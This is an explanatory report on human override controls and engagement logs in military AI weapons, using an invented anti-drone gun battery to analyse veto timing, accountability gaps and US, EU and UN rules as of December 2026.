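# Human override and audit logs in military AI systems

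## What overrides and logs do, and what an accountability gap is

Military AI systems find, identify and attack targets, or advise the people who do. Designers usually give a person a button, command or switch to override the system. An override is any human action that prevents or stops what the system would otherwise do, such as refusing a target, breaking off an attack or shutting the whole system down. A system can also keep an engagement log, an automatic record of what it and its operators did in each engagement. An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target, from selection to effect, and an operator is a person who runs or supervises the system during use.

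An override can prevent a mistaken attack while there is still time. A log helps people who were not present, such as investigators, courts and engineers, work out afterwards what happened and who did what. Both matter more as software takes over the choice of target. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that an autonomous weapon is triggered by its surroundings, so its user does not choose or know the specific target, or when and where the weapon will apply force. Someone who fires a rifle can usually explain what they aimed at and why, but with an autonomous weapon, part of that explanation exists only as data inside the machine, if the data was kept.

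### An example battery

An invented gun battery that protects a military base against drones serves as an example. Its sensors detect a drone at 2,000 m, its software takes 8 seconds to classify the detected object, and its gun can hit a drone up to 1,000 m away. One operator watches a console and can veto an attack; without a veto, the battery fires. The console also has a disable toggle, often called a kill switch, which turns off the battery's ability to fire. An operating mode is a setting that changes how a system behaves, such as live, training or maintenance. The battery has a debug mode for finding faults, which may change what the battery logs or which safety checks it runs.

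Real weapons resemble this one. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives the Goalkeeper and Phalanx guns as early cases in which sensor input could trigger force, in their case against incoming projectiles. Such defensive weapons have drawn comparatively little legal and ethical concern. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, helps to explain why: they often stay in one place beside their operator and attack only set types of target. They are also common. *Meaning-less human control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, uses a SIPRI estimate that 89 states operate air defences of some kind. These systems keep a human operator, but their functions are increasingly automated, so an operator's presence does not show how much that person controls.

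### One engagement from detection to effect

Soldiers call the sequence that ends in an attack the kill chain. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the law and policy journal Just Security, divides it into identifying, tracking and engaging a target. A finer division is more useful for the battery, because the person's options change within each of those stages.

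| Stage | What the software does | What a person can do | What a log can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any drone appears | Runs in the mode that the crew chose | Decide whether to switch the battery on, and with what limits | Operating mode, settings, crew on duty |
| Detection at 2,000 m | Picks up an object and starts to track it | Use the disable toggle | Time, position, sensor data |
| Classification over 8 seconds | Works out what the object is | Use the disable toggle, without yet knowing what the object is | The result, and how confident the software was |
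| Announcement | Shows the target on the console | Veto the attack | What the screen showed, and when |
| Firing at 1,000 m or closer | Aims and fires unless the operator has vetoed | Stop further bursts | The command to fire, any veto, the time each one arrived |
| Effect | Checks whether the drone is still flying | Stop a second attack | Hit or miss, known damage |

The veto window is the time between the announcement of a target and the last moment at which a person can stop the attack. When a drone is detected 1,000 m outside the gun's range, classification takes the first 8 seconds of its approach, and the operator has only the remaining time to act. If the drone covers the distance in less than 8 seconds, it is in range before the console shows what it is. For a fast drone, the window may therefore shrink to almost nothing even though the veto button works perfectly. Once the gun has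 fired, the operator can prevent the next burst but cannot recall the rounds in the air.

The table also shows that human control begins before the veto. Boulanin and colleagues group the measures into limits on how the weapon operates, control of the environment around it, and supervision by a person who can intervene. The battery's disable toggle is a limit on operation, since they put deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms in that group. Keeping civilians out of the area under the line of fire controls the environment, and the veto is a form of supervision. These measures can fail independently. For example, an operator may have a good veto button while the road beyond the fence, where rounds that miss come down, is crowded.

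Someone also has to choose the battery's safe state, the condition it enters when a person stops it or it loses contact. The obvious choice is to hold fire, which protects whoever is in front of the gun but removes the base's defence against a real attack. A crew under fire therefore has a reason to leave the toggle alone. If the toggle is the only override, the crew must either accept a doubtful shot or switch off the whole battery.

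### How much a person decides

The battery is a supervised system because it can attack without approval of each target while a person watches and can stop it. Other weapons need more or less human involvement. The Pentagon distinguishes semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons, while academic writers tend to describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop". Just Security points out that people often use these terms interchangeably. The legal definitions affect which rules apply, but for overrides and logs, the most useful test is what happens when the operator does nothing.

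When a system needs an operator's approval for each target, the operator can override it and prevent the attack by doing nothing. Stop Killer Robots reported in 2022 that many loitering munitions, which circle over an area looking for targets, work this way.

In a supervised system, doing nothing lets the attack proceed. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces the Pentagon's definition, which covers weapons that can select and engage targets alone but are "designed to allow operators to override operation of the weapon system." The definition concerns what designers intended operators to be able to do. If an operator is distracted, overloaded or late, the attack proceeds just as it would if the operator had looked carefully and agreed.

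When a system runs without supervision, nobody can step in after launch. The user can only set limits beforehand on area, duration and type of target, perhaps with a timer that ends the mission. Whether anyone has fielded such weapons is disputed. Just Security cites the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, from the AI news outlet Transformer, maintains that people are still involved somewhere in the kill chain of every current weapon. The V2U claim comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source on Russian arms, and confirming Transformer's claim would require knowledge of many secret programmes. The Israeli Harpy, which has hunted radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably met the Pentagon's technical definition of an autonomous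 weapon long before the current dispute.

Some software has no weapon attached and only recommends targets. Specialists call it decision support, and SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* compares its risks with those of autonomous weapons across the targeting cycle. A person must act before anything happens, but *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) points out that the software's output may shape decisions made under time pressure and uncertainty. That study examined the Pentagon's process for buying software and found no dedicated document for human oversight of AI among the core requirements. It warns that a targeting tool could reach the field without documented limits on its use or an explicit technical means of override. The person can always decline the advice, so a purchaser might see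 no need for an override, but declining requires time and some independent reason for doubt. A log that records only the person's final decision would not show whether they had either.

A weapon can move between these categories without any change to its hardware. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator in the field must make the final decision to engage or abort. Control can also pass from a human to the weapon during an engagement. The Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine, can complete its attack alone after a human has picked the target, according to Transformer. In that case an investigator needs to know both that a human approved the attack and whether anyone could still have called the drone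 back when, say, a civilian walked into view.

The battery's commander could run it in a supervised mode, in which the gun fires unless the operator stops it, or in a mode that requires approval for each target. If the log for an engagement shows no input from the operator, that is normal in the supervised mode, but in the approval mode it means the gun should never have fired. Unless the log also records the operating mode, nobody can tell a normal engagement from a serious malfunction.

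### Why an override needs a record, and a record an override

Suppose the battery fires on a civilian survey drone, and the falling wreckage kills a farm worker outside the fence. The operator insists she pressed the veto, and the manufacturer insists the software always stops the gun when the veto is pressed. She may have pressed it in time but a software fault kept it from working, or she may have pressed it too late. The signal may have failed between the console and the gun. She may also wrongly remember pressing it. Each explanation calls for a different remedy and perhaps puts a different party at fault. Without a record of the press, the signal's arrival and the command to fire, an investigator has only the accounts of two parties with a stake in the outcome.

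Successful overrides are even harder to check, because the only visible result is that the weapon doesn't fire. If an operator vetoes an attack on an approaching drone and the gun stays silent, the veto may have worked, but the gun could also have jammed or the drone could have turned away. A unit might therefore believe for months that its veto works, based on engagements in which the veto made no difference. Tests before fielding help, but they cover only the conditions that the testers thought of.

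The reverse failure is a good log with an override that cannot act in time. The log might record the announcement, a veto one second later, and a command to fire that went out before the veto. Investigators could then explain the worker's death, and engineers could repair the design before the next engagement, but the log could not have prevented the death.

Researchers on AI control increasingly treat override and logging separately. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus report on civilian AI agents from a meeting in Singapore, list auditability, interruptibility and human oversight as distinct principles. For cyber weapons, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a human control score that rates override and audit separately and gives override the most weight. The paper builds on the work of the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen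 van den Hoven. They argue that a system is under meaningful human control when it responds to the relevant human reasons and its outcomes trace back to a person who understood what it could do. Giving override the most weight makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm. But when the audit trail is poor, an assessor who gives override a high score is relying mostly on the designer's word and on tests, so the two scores are less independent than the scheme implies.

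The link between overrides and logs is closer when the operator did nothing. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposal for auditing groups of factory robots, treats a required halt that nobody sent as a possible cause of an accident, just as it treats a command that somebody sent. It also separates whether someone breached a duty from whether the breach changed the outcome. In the battery example, an operator who should have vetoed and did not has breached a duty, but her failure contributed to the death only if a veto at that moment would have stopped the gun. To determine whether her failure contributed, an investigator needs both a record of her inaction and evidence that the override was working.

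### Two ways for nobody to answer

An accountability gap occurs when nobody can be made to answer for a harm. This can happen because no person is liable under the law, or because the evidence that would identify the liable person is missing. People often confuse these two causes, which need quite different remedies.

The legal worry is the older one in this debate. Christof Heyns's 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* to the United Nations warned that lethal robots might be unacceptable because "no adequate system of legal accountability can be devised". *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems with cyber weapons. Software cannot form criminal intent, and a commander may authorise a system long before it attacks and could then disclaim knowledge of what it did. Lawyers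 disagree about how far existing doctrine covers such cases. Some governments try to close the gap by naming a responsible person in advance. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Australian defence policy requires an identifiable officer to answer for the actions, decisions and results of each AI-enabled function, and does not allow accountability to be transferred to a technology.

A named officer cannot make up for missing evidence, however. If the battery kills someone and its log is blank, the officer may accept general responsibility, but nobody can establish whether the cause was a careless operator, a faulty classifier or a bad order. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, compares good logs to an aircraft's black box because independent analysts can use them to reconstruct events, identify causes and assign responsibility. Ordinary technical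 logs often fall short of that. Du and Chen observe that engineers build them for debugging, so a reader cannot use them to prove who wrote an entry, which entry came first or whether the record is complete. Once liability is at stake, the parties can dispute each of these points. Du and Chen write about factories, but a weapon's maker, its crew and its commander have at least as much reason to blame one another.

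The 2020 campaign in Libya is an example of the evidence problem. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Just Security recounts that some analysts took this as fully autonomous use, while the manufacturer, STM, disputes the description and maintains that a human operator performs the drone's precision strikes. A trustworthy log of the data link and the last human command would do much to settle the dispute, but no such log is public.

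Evidence can also exist without reaching the people who need it. Malik and colleagues point out that a state could satisfy every evidentiary requirement of international law internally and disclose none of the evidence at home. Other records cover only part of what happened. An unnamed source, quoted by The Verge and cited by Transformer, said that OpenAI's filters on military use of its models could not confirm that a human had reviewed a strike decision beforehand. That is one anonymous account of one supplier, but the difficulty is general, because a company can log the use of its own software without seeing what the soldier using it did.

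Missing legal duties and missing logs are separate problems, and fixing one does not fix the other. Evidence can easily go missing without any bad intent. When a technician switches on the battery's debug mode to trace a sensor fault, the software stops writing engagement records to save processing time, but the gun stays loaded. If a drone then appears and the battery fires, there may be an operator on duty, a commander who answers for the weapon and a law that plainly applies to both, but no record of what either could have done.

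## What current rules require of overrides and records

If the US Army decides to buy the battery, the officer who runs the purchase must follow a short list of ethical principles and one Pentagon directive that explicitly covers autonomous weapons. Bills before Congress would also require records of each engagement, but none had become law by early December 2026. The European Union has more specific rules on logs and stop buttons, but they cover civilian AI and exclude weapons.

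### What binds the Pentagon now

Directive 3000.09 is an internal US Defense Department order. It binds the department's staff and reaches manufacturers through the requirements those staff write into contracts. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). One officer could conclude that the battery complies because a trained person chose to switch it on. Another could conclude that judgment requires a real chance to veto each target, so the battery would be in breach if a drone came too fast for anyone to veto the shot.

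The directive is more specific about controls. Operators must have an understandable interface, feedback on the weapon's status, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The directive has less on records. It requires technologies and data sources that the department's staff can audit, which helps an engineer examine how the weapon works, but it does not explicitly require a log of each engagement. A battery could probably comply without recording whether the operator used the veto.

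In 2026 the department's commitment to the human-judgment rule became less clear. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed that the department's January memo on AI "apparently removed" the rule. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the word "apparently" suggests that it inferred the removal. A memo can leave out a requirement without repealing the directive that contains it. The Arms Control Association, writing in the summer, still treated the rule as established in Directive 3000.09, and a House committee drafted an instruction to revise the directive, which would make little sense if the directive had lapsed. An officer should therefore treat the directive as binding. The memo may still change how people apply it. By Human Rights Watch's account, the memo prioritizes faster AI adoption in pursuit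 of "Military AI Dominance", so an officer who holds up a purchase to improve the veto may get less support from superiors.

In February 2026 the department rejected conditions set by the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its products in fully autonomous weapons. Its competitor OpenAI then accepted "any lawful use", which Human Rights Watch describes as a new government requirement. A supplier that must accept every lawful use cannot make a human veto a condition of sale, so any protection has to come from the law or the department's own rules.

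The department also adopted five Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in February 2020, two of which are relevant to the battery. The "traceable" principle concerns methods, data sources and documentation that staff can understand and audit. The "governable" principle includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither sets a test or a time limit, so a disable toggle that took a minute to work might still count as governable, even though the gun would have finished firing long before then.

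Congress passed AI provisions in the defence act for fiscal 2026. The Institute for Law & AI lists among the most notable a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard framework for assessing the models the department uses. Neither sets rules for stopping a weapon or recording what it did.

### The Senate committee's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee included a framework for autonomous weapons in its version of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill, the annual law that sets military policy. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, the weapons would have to let operators supervise them, include methods for intervention or termination, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. They would also have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of target selection data and logic. These duties would be harder to remove from a statute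 than from a directive, because the department could not drop them by itself.

The required records on target selection would help an investigator explain why the battery's software mistook a civilian survey drone for a threat, but they would not show whether the operator pressed the veto, since a button press is neither target data nor part of the selection logic. The requirement for manual control suits a vehicle that a driver can take over. A crew that takes manual control of the battery may be unable to aim at a fast drone by hand, in which case manual control would amount to holding fire.

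The draft also uses the directive's undefined phrase. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would essentially ban using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Officials can use their discretion in applying a vague policy, but a vague prohibition leaves them unsure what is illegal. Commanders would also have to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, which a department could read as a duty to name someone to hold accountable afterwards, whether or not that person could have stopped the attack.

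The draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that covered weapons work as anticipated against adversaries who adapt. The Arms Control Association points out that this year's Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds, so the office would have to do more work with less money if Congress agreed to both.

The committee reported its text to the U.S. Senate as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) on 15 June. For officers following the bill, the relevant sections include 1653, on human oversight of the use of force, and 1647, on policy for autonomous weapons and the acquisition of AI. Section 802 is also relevant because it would restrict some funds until the department reports on and revises how it runs its software acquisition pathway. The study described earlier found no dedicated document for human oversight among the core requirements of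 that purchasing process. A revision would be a natural place to add one, although the section's title does not mention oversight.

The House Armed Services Committee would direct the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The article quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calling this a "big change". The directive deals with weapons, so software that only draws up target lists can fall outside it. The House provision would bring at least some of that software under the directive.

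None of this is settled. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports the bill's status as of 17 November. The House passed its version, H.R.8800, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed 50–46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed, and the Senate had not taken up the bill since. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described lawmakers as still trying to attach limits on chip exports. A provision for a new command to run autonomous warfare is also in doubt, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

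If Congress does not enact a final bill before 3 January 2027, both versions expire, though the language could return. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig expects Senator Jack Reed to chair the Armed Services Committee. Reed and Senator Chris Coons introduced the bill that the committee's framework largely follows. An officer planning a weapon that will enter service in several years would be unwise to design it only for today's directive.

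### What the HALO Act would add on records

Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act, S.4697), on 8 June, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. The HALO Act is a poor guide to what Congress will pass, because the committee's draft instead follows Reed and Coons and borrows from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. However, the HALO Act is the most detailed of these texts on stopping weapons and keeping records. Much of its wording comes from Directive 3000.09, and its additions suggest what its drafters thought the directive lacked.

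The bill's main addition is a duty to create and maintain records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions", detailed enough for a later review of whether everyone complied with the rules. An investigator of the farm worker's death could check the operator's account against these records. But she may have done nothing, and the bill does not expressly require a record of inaction. A log with no veto in it would not show whether she agreed with the attack or did not know it was coming.

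"Decision logic" is also hard to turn into a specification. If the battery classifies drones with a trained neural network, there may be no readable rule to write down. The manufacturer might record the software version, sensor input and confidence score, or it might file a general description of the algorithm as the decision logic. Only the first kind of record would help reconstruct a particular engagement. A lawyer could cite the "sufficiently detailed" standard to argue afterwards that a log was inadequate, but the standard does not specify which fields to store or for how long.

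The HALO Act also requires the Secretary of Defense to ensure that a designated commander is accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed. It defines that commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. Read literally, this could be a general in another country who has never seen the weapon.

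The bill would also require three senior officials to verify, before a weapon enters service, that its interface provides "secure logging to enable traceability". It does not define "secure", so a log might well qualify without being tamper-evident. A tamper-evident log allows later changes or deletions to be detected, even if they cannot be prevented. Encryption can keep an enemy out of a log while still allowing a technician with the right password to delete an entry unnoticed, and the technician's unit may have the most to lose from that entry.

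The HALO Act's requirement for "anti-tamper mechanisms" does not solve this problem either. In Pentagon usage, the term mostly describes ways to stop an adversary who gets hold of a weapon from reverse engineering or altering it. The bill lists these mechanisms beside cybersecurity and system safety, and measures them against existing military standards. They protect the weapon, perhaps including the hardware that holds the log, from outsiders, but they do not let an investigator find out whether the army that owns the battery has edited its records. The bill's audit provision is also limited because it makes the weapon's technologies and data sources available only to department staff with the necessary clearance. An outside court or the farm worker's family would have no right to them under this clause.

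### What the HALO Act would add on stopping

The HALO Act requires that "clear procedures exist" for trained operators to activate, terminate and disable all weapon system functions. Because the clause requires procedures rather than an override mechanism, a manual page telling the crew to unplug the weapon could arguably comply. The bill also sets no limit on how long the procedure may take. The recorder is part of the weapon system and the clause makes no exception for it, so a toggle that disables every function would also stop the log when investigators most want to know what happened next. A contract that uses this wording should require the log to keep running after the toggle is used.

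Under the clause, the operator would get real-time or near-real-time status feedback, including on whether the system's data inputs are reliable. This could help in the seconds before a veto, because an operator who knows a sensor is degraded has reason to doubt the target on the screen. The clause does not specifically require the console to confirm that a veto has reached the gun.

The bill also requires an automatic stop. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within its permitted time, area and set of targets, it must terminate the engagement. The operator and commander must then assess what went wrong and recommend changes before preparing to engage again. The bill requires no such review after a human veto. If an operator blocks an attack on a survey drone that the software has mislabelled as hostile, the crew could carry on without anyone examining the fault, even though it might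 kill someone later.

A separate clause covers lost communications for weapons on unmanned platforms. A weapon that loses contact must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. It may still finish an attack on a target chosen before the link failed, even though nobody can call it off, a trade-off that designers dispute. The HALO Act does not define an unmanned platform, and a battery with its operator at a console may not count as one. In that case, the clause would not apply if the cable between the console and the gun were cut.

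### Re-testing when the weapon changes

Software updates can alter an override or a log after the weapon has passed its tests. The HALO Act requires further testing of "any new or revised operating states" once a weapon is in service, to establish how it behaves in each one. Testers must also evaluate changes to the state transition matrix, the table showing which operating states a weapon can enter from which others, and decide whether the whole system needs testing again. These provisions largely repeat ones in Directive 3000.09, so an officer must already follow them, whether or not the bill passes.

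The provisions come closer than anything else in US policy to covering a change of mode, but they concern behaviour under test and do not require the weapon to record its mode or keep logging when the mode changes. They also treat the states that existed at the initial operational test as the baseline, so a debug mode present from the beginning would not be new. A tester who checked only that the gun still aimed correctly in that mode could report a satisfactory result without noticing that the log had stopped.

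The bill separately requires a variant of an approved weapon to repeat the senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ materially from those of the original. Changes to logging are not on the list, so a manufacturer could remove the battery's recorder to save weight and keep the approval, unless the reviewers considered the recorder part of an algorithm.

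The requirements for testing operators are weaker. The HALO Act provides that tests "may include" how operators respond, to ensure that they have time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. Because this testing is optional, an officer under pressure to deliver can lawfully skip it. One strength of the testing duties is that they apply "regardless of the acquisition pathway", so a weapon bought through the faster software process would need the same tests as any other.

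The bill would require an annual report on gaps in the infrastructure for traceability, audit and forensics, and would have the Pentagon's chief AI officer turn the 2020 principles into "concrete, testable requirements". These provisions suggest that its drafters did not expect the Pentagon to be ready. The bill is also tied to the principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, and would require any revision to be made public at least 30 days before it takes effect. This would make it harder for a later memo to weaken the principles unnoticed.

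### Who escapes the HALO Act

Most of these requirements may not apply to the battery. Advance review, in which senior officials approve a weapon before development and again before fielding, is not required for supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation against time-critical or saturation attacks and target equipment, not people. The battery fits that description. Its operators' actions would still have to be recorded, but secure logging is required only in the review before fielding, so no one has to show that an exempt weapon's log is secure.

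The HALO Act withdraws this exemption where the engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. A farm outside the fence is neither, so the battery could skip the review even though rounds that miss fall on farmland and a worker on a tractor is as vulnerable to falling wreckage as someone in a city.

A wider exemption would remove nearly all the bill's other requirements. It applies when the time between detecting a threat and intercepting it is too short for a person to authorise each engagement, and when death or serious injury is not reasonably foreseeable. The bill's rules on design, advance review and prohibited uses then do not apply to systems used only against incoming munitions, rockets, artillery, mortars and missiles, "or" to "unmanned aircraft systems". The bill's drafters probably meant defences against unmanned aircraft, such as the battery,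 but the wording could exempt the aircraft themselves, including armed drones.

Even on the friendlier reading, the exemption is hard to apply to a weapon used against both slow and fast targets. A drone flying at 50 m/s takes 20 seconds to travel from detection at 2,000 m to the gun's maximum range, which leaves the operator 12 seconds to veto the engagement once the software has classified the drone. A drone flying at 125 m/s covers the same distance in 8 seconds, which leaves no time for a veto. The rules on records might therefore apply to the first engagement but not the second, although the hardware, crew and software were the same, and a manufacturer cannot sensibly install a recorder that the law requires only for slow drones.

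If wreckage kills the farm worker, the condition about foreseeable death will lead the parties to argue about whether anyone could have foreseen it. The best evidence would be records of earlier engagements and of where their debris fell, but those records might not exist if the commander had treated the battery as exempt. An officer who wants a defence against that argument would do better to keep the log and not use the exemption.

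The HALO Act also exempts cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms, systems that are not weapons, and systems whose sole purpose and outcome is identifying potential targets. The bill therefore does not require records for software that only finds targets for a human planner, however deadly the attacks that follow. The exemptions do not cover the testing requirements, so an exempt battery would still need tests of its new operating states. Those tests may be the most useful protection the bill still provides for such a battery.

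The Act would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the Secretary of Defense would then have another 180 days to review weapons already in use. He would have to stop all use of any weapon he could not certify as compliant. That requirement is difficult to reconcile with the same passage's provision that his repair plan may include a justification for continued use in the meantime. In practice, commanders who depend on a weapon would rely on the justification.

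### Rules outside the United States

The officer has to comply with the existing law of armed conflict, which governs whom the battery may attack but does not specify a log or a stop button. Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that limits arms such as incendiary weapons. When they met in Geneva in early 2026, Human Rights Watch urged them to strengthen a draft treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The convention's members work by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. They were due to hold a review conference in November 2026, but even a protocol adopted there could not have bound anyone by December, because a new protocol takes effect only six months after twenty states consent to be bound by it.

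JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, is the British equivalent of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Both are internal instructions, not laws, so the ministry can change JSP 936 without a vote in Parliament.

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but its wording on civilian systems is still worth reading. Civilian systems classed as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or policing, must have the technical means to record events automatically over their lifetime. Companies must keep those logs for at least six months. The people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on what the system recommends.

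A purchaser could adapt much of this for the battery. Automatic recording is better than a general duty to maintain records, which a crew could try to meet by filling in a form after the engagement. Requiring a safe state would make the manufacturer decide in advance what the gun does when someone presses stop. The six-month minimum would need to be longer, because investigating a death can take years. Like the American texts, however, the EU's logging rules neither require later deletions to be detectable nor single out changes of operating mode for recording.

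| Text | Force in December 2026 | Stopping the weapon | Records | Left unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binds the US Defense Department | Clear procedures for switching functions off; the weapon ends or refers back an engagement that exceeds its limits | Technologies and data sources that staff can audit | An engagement log; tamper evidence; recording of the mode, although new operating states need tests |
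| US AI principles of 2020 | Department policy | Ability to disengage or deactivate | Auditable methods, data sources and documentation | Any test or time limit; tamper evidence; changes of mode |
| Senate committee's draft, S.4784, in the Arms Control Association's summary | Not enacted | Methods for intervention or termination; fail-safes for manual control | Target selection data and logic | Operator actions; tamper evidence; recording of the mode |
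| HALO Act, S.4697 | Not enacted | Clear procedures for disabling all functions; limits on attacks after lost communications | Target selection data, decision logic and operator actions; secure logging for weapons that need advance review | Tamper evidence; how long to keep records; operator inaction; recording of the mode, although new operating states need tests |
| EU AI Act | Law, but excludes military use | Stop button or similar procedure leading to a safe state | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Tamper evidence; changes of mode |

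## Designing an override that can still stop the weapon

None of these texts sets a time limit for a stop to take effect. The battery's designers have to work one out from the drone's speed, the gun's range and the delay between pressing a button and its effect. They also have to decide what the gun does when nobody can reach it, and who besides the operator can turn it off.

### The last moment for each kind of override

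A veto cancels one attack before the gun fires and leaves the rest of the battery running, so a mistaken veto lets through only one drone. A veto works only if its signal reaches the gun before the command to fire.

An operator can abort an attack in flight only if the munition can still receive the order and carry it out safely. The battery's rounds can do neither. Suppose the base bought an interceptor drone instead, which takes 10 seconds to reach its target and needs 2 seconds to turn away. With a 1-second delay on the link, the operator has 7 seconds after launch to abort, and less if jamming breaks the link sooner. If the interceptor then destroys itself over the road, fragments fall there, and if it circles, it stays armed until its power runs out. Designers have to choose in advance where an aborted interceptor will go.

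The crew can use the disable toggle to prevent future attacks at any time, as long as the line to the gun is intact. For an attack already under way, the toggle stops being useful when the veto does. If the interceptor's toggle turned off only the launcher, it would have no effect on a drone in the air, but an operator who pressed a switch marked "off" could reasonably think she had stopped everything. The toggle should either send the abort order as well or have a label that makes this limit clear.

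A commander can also withdraw the battery's authority to fire over a certain area or at a certain type of target, for example by closing the sector above the farm while people are working there. Boulanin and colleagues describe this kind of limit on operation. Crews can set such limits before switching the weapon on, but tightening one during an operation is an override. It can take effect earlier than a veto, and nobody has to be watching the console when the drone appears. If the software checks its permissions only when it selects a target, closing the sector won't stop it from firing at a drone it is already tracking, so it should check again immediately before firing.

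A munition that has lost contact cannot receive an order withdrawing permission to attack. One remedy is to make the permission expire unless the commander renews it, say every ten minutes, but an enemy can then disarm the weapon by jamming the renewals.

### How long the operator has

A drone has to cover 1,000 m between detection and the gun's range, so the time before the gun can fire is that distance divided by its speed. The 8 seconds of classification come off that time, and so does the delay of about 1 second while a veto travels down the link and stops the gun. What remains is the time in which a press still works:

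usable window = (1,000 m ÷ speed) − 8 s − 1 s

A drone flying at 40 m/s comes into range after 25 seconds. The veto window is 17 seconds, and a one-second delay leaves 16 of them usable. At 100 m/s, the drone comes into range after 10 seconds and the window shrinks to 2 seconds, of which 1 is usable.

| Speed of drone | In range after | Veto window | Usable after the delay | Share per drone if four arrive together |
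|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m/s | 25 s | 17 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| 50 m/s | 20 s | 12 s | 11 s | 2.75 s |
| 100 m/s | 10 s | 2 s | 1 s | 0.25 s |
| 125 m/s | 8 s | none | none | none |

The usable window shrinks to zero at a drone speed of about 111 m/s. The 1-second delay also matters for slow drones, because the veto button still looks active in the last second before the shot, when pressing it can no longer stop the gun. If the operator presses it 24.5 seconds after detecting the 40 m/s drone, the signal arrives half a second after the gun fires. She could then truthfully say that she pressed before the shot, and the manufacturer could truthfully say that no veto had reached the gun by then. The console's countdown should therefore reach zero one second before the shot, at the last moment a press can still stop it.

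Four slow drones arriving together share the same 16 seconds, which gives the operator 4 seconds for each if she divides her attention equally and loses no time switching between them. In the supervised mode the gun fires at any drone she does not get to, while in the mode that needs approval it lets that drone through. The console could help by listing the targets with the least certain classifications first, so that she spends most of the 16 seconds on the one at the top. This works only if the software's confidence is a good guide to its errors, and the survey drone that it misclassifies as a threat with high confidence would be at the bottom of the list. An attacker could also cut the time per drone without interfering with the console, since sixteen slow drones would leave the operator one second each.

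Designers can allow more time for an override in several ways, each with a drawback. A sensor that detects drones at 3,000 m adds 25 seconds for a drone flying at 40 m/s and 10 seconds for one at 100 m/s, but it will probably cost more and pick up more birds. Halving the classification time adds 4 seconds at any speed, but may cause more errors. Holding fire until the drone is 800 m away adds 5 seconds for the slower drone and 2 for the faster one, but leaves the gun less time to hit it before it reaches the base.

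A cheaper change is to let the operator refuse a target before the software has classified it. If the console shows a camera picture of the object at 2,000 m, with a button to hold fire on that object alone, the usable window grows to 24 seconds at 40 m/s and 9 seconds at 100 m/s. She would decide without the software's label, which is a disadvantage if the label is usually right. It may also be an advantage, since she would form her own view of the picture before seeing the label.

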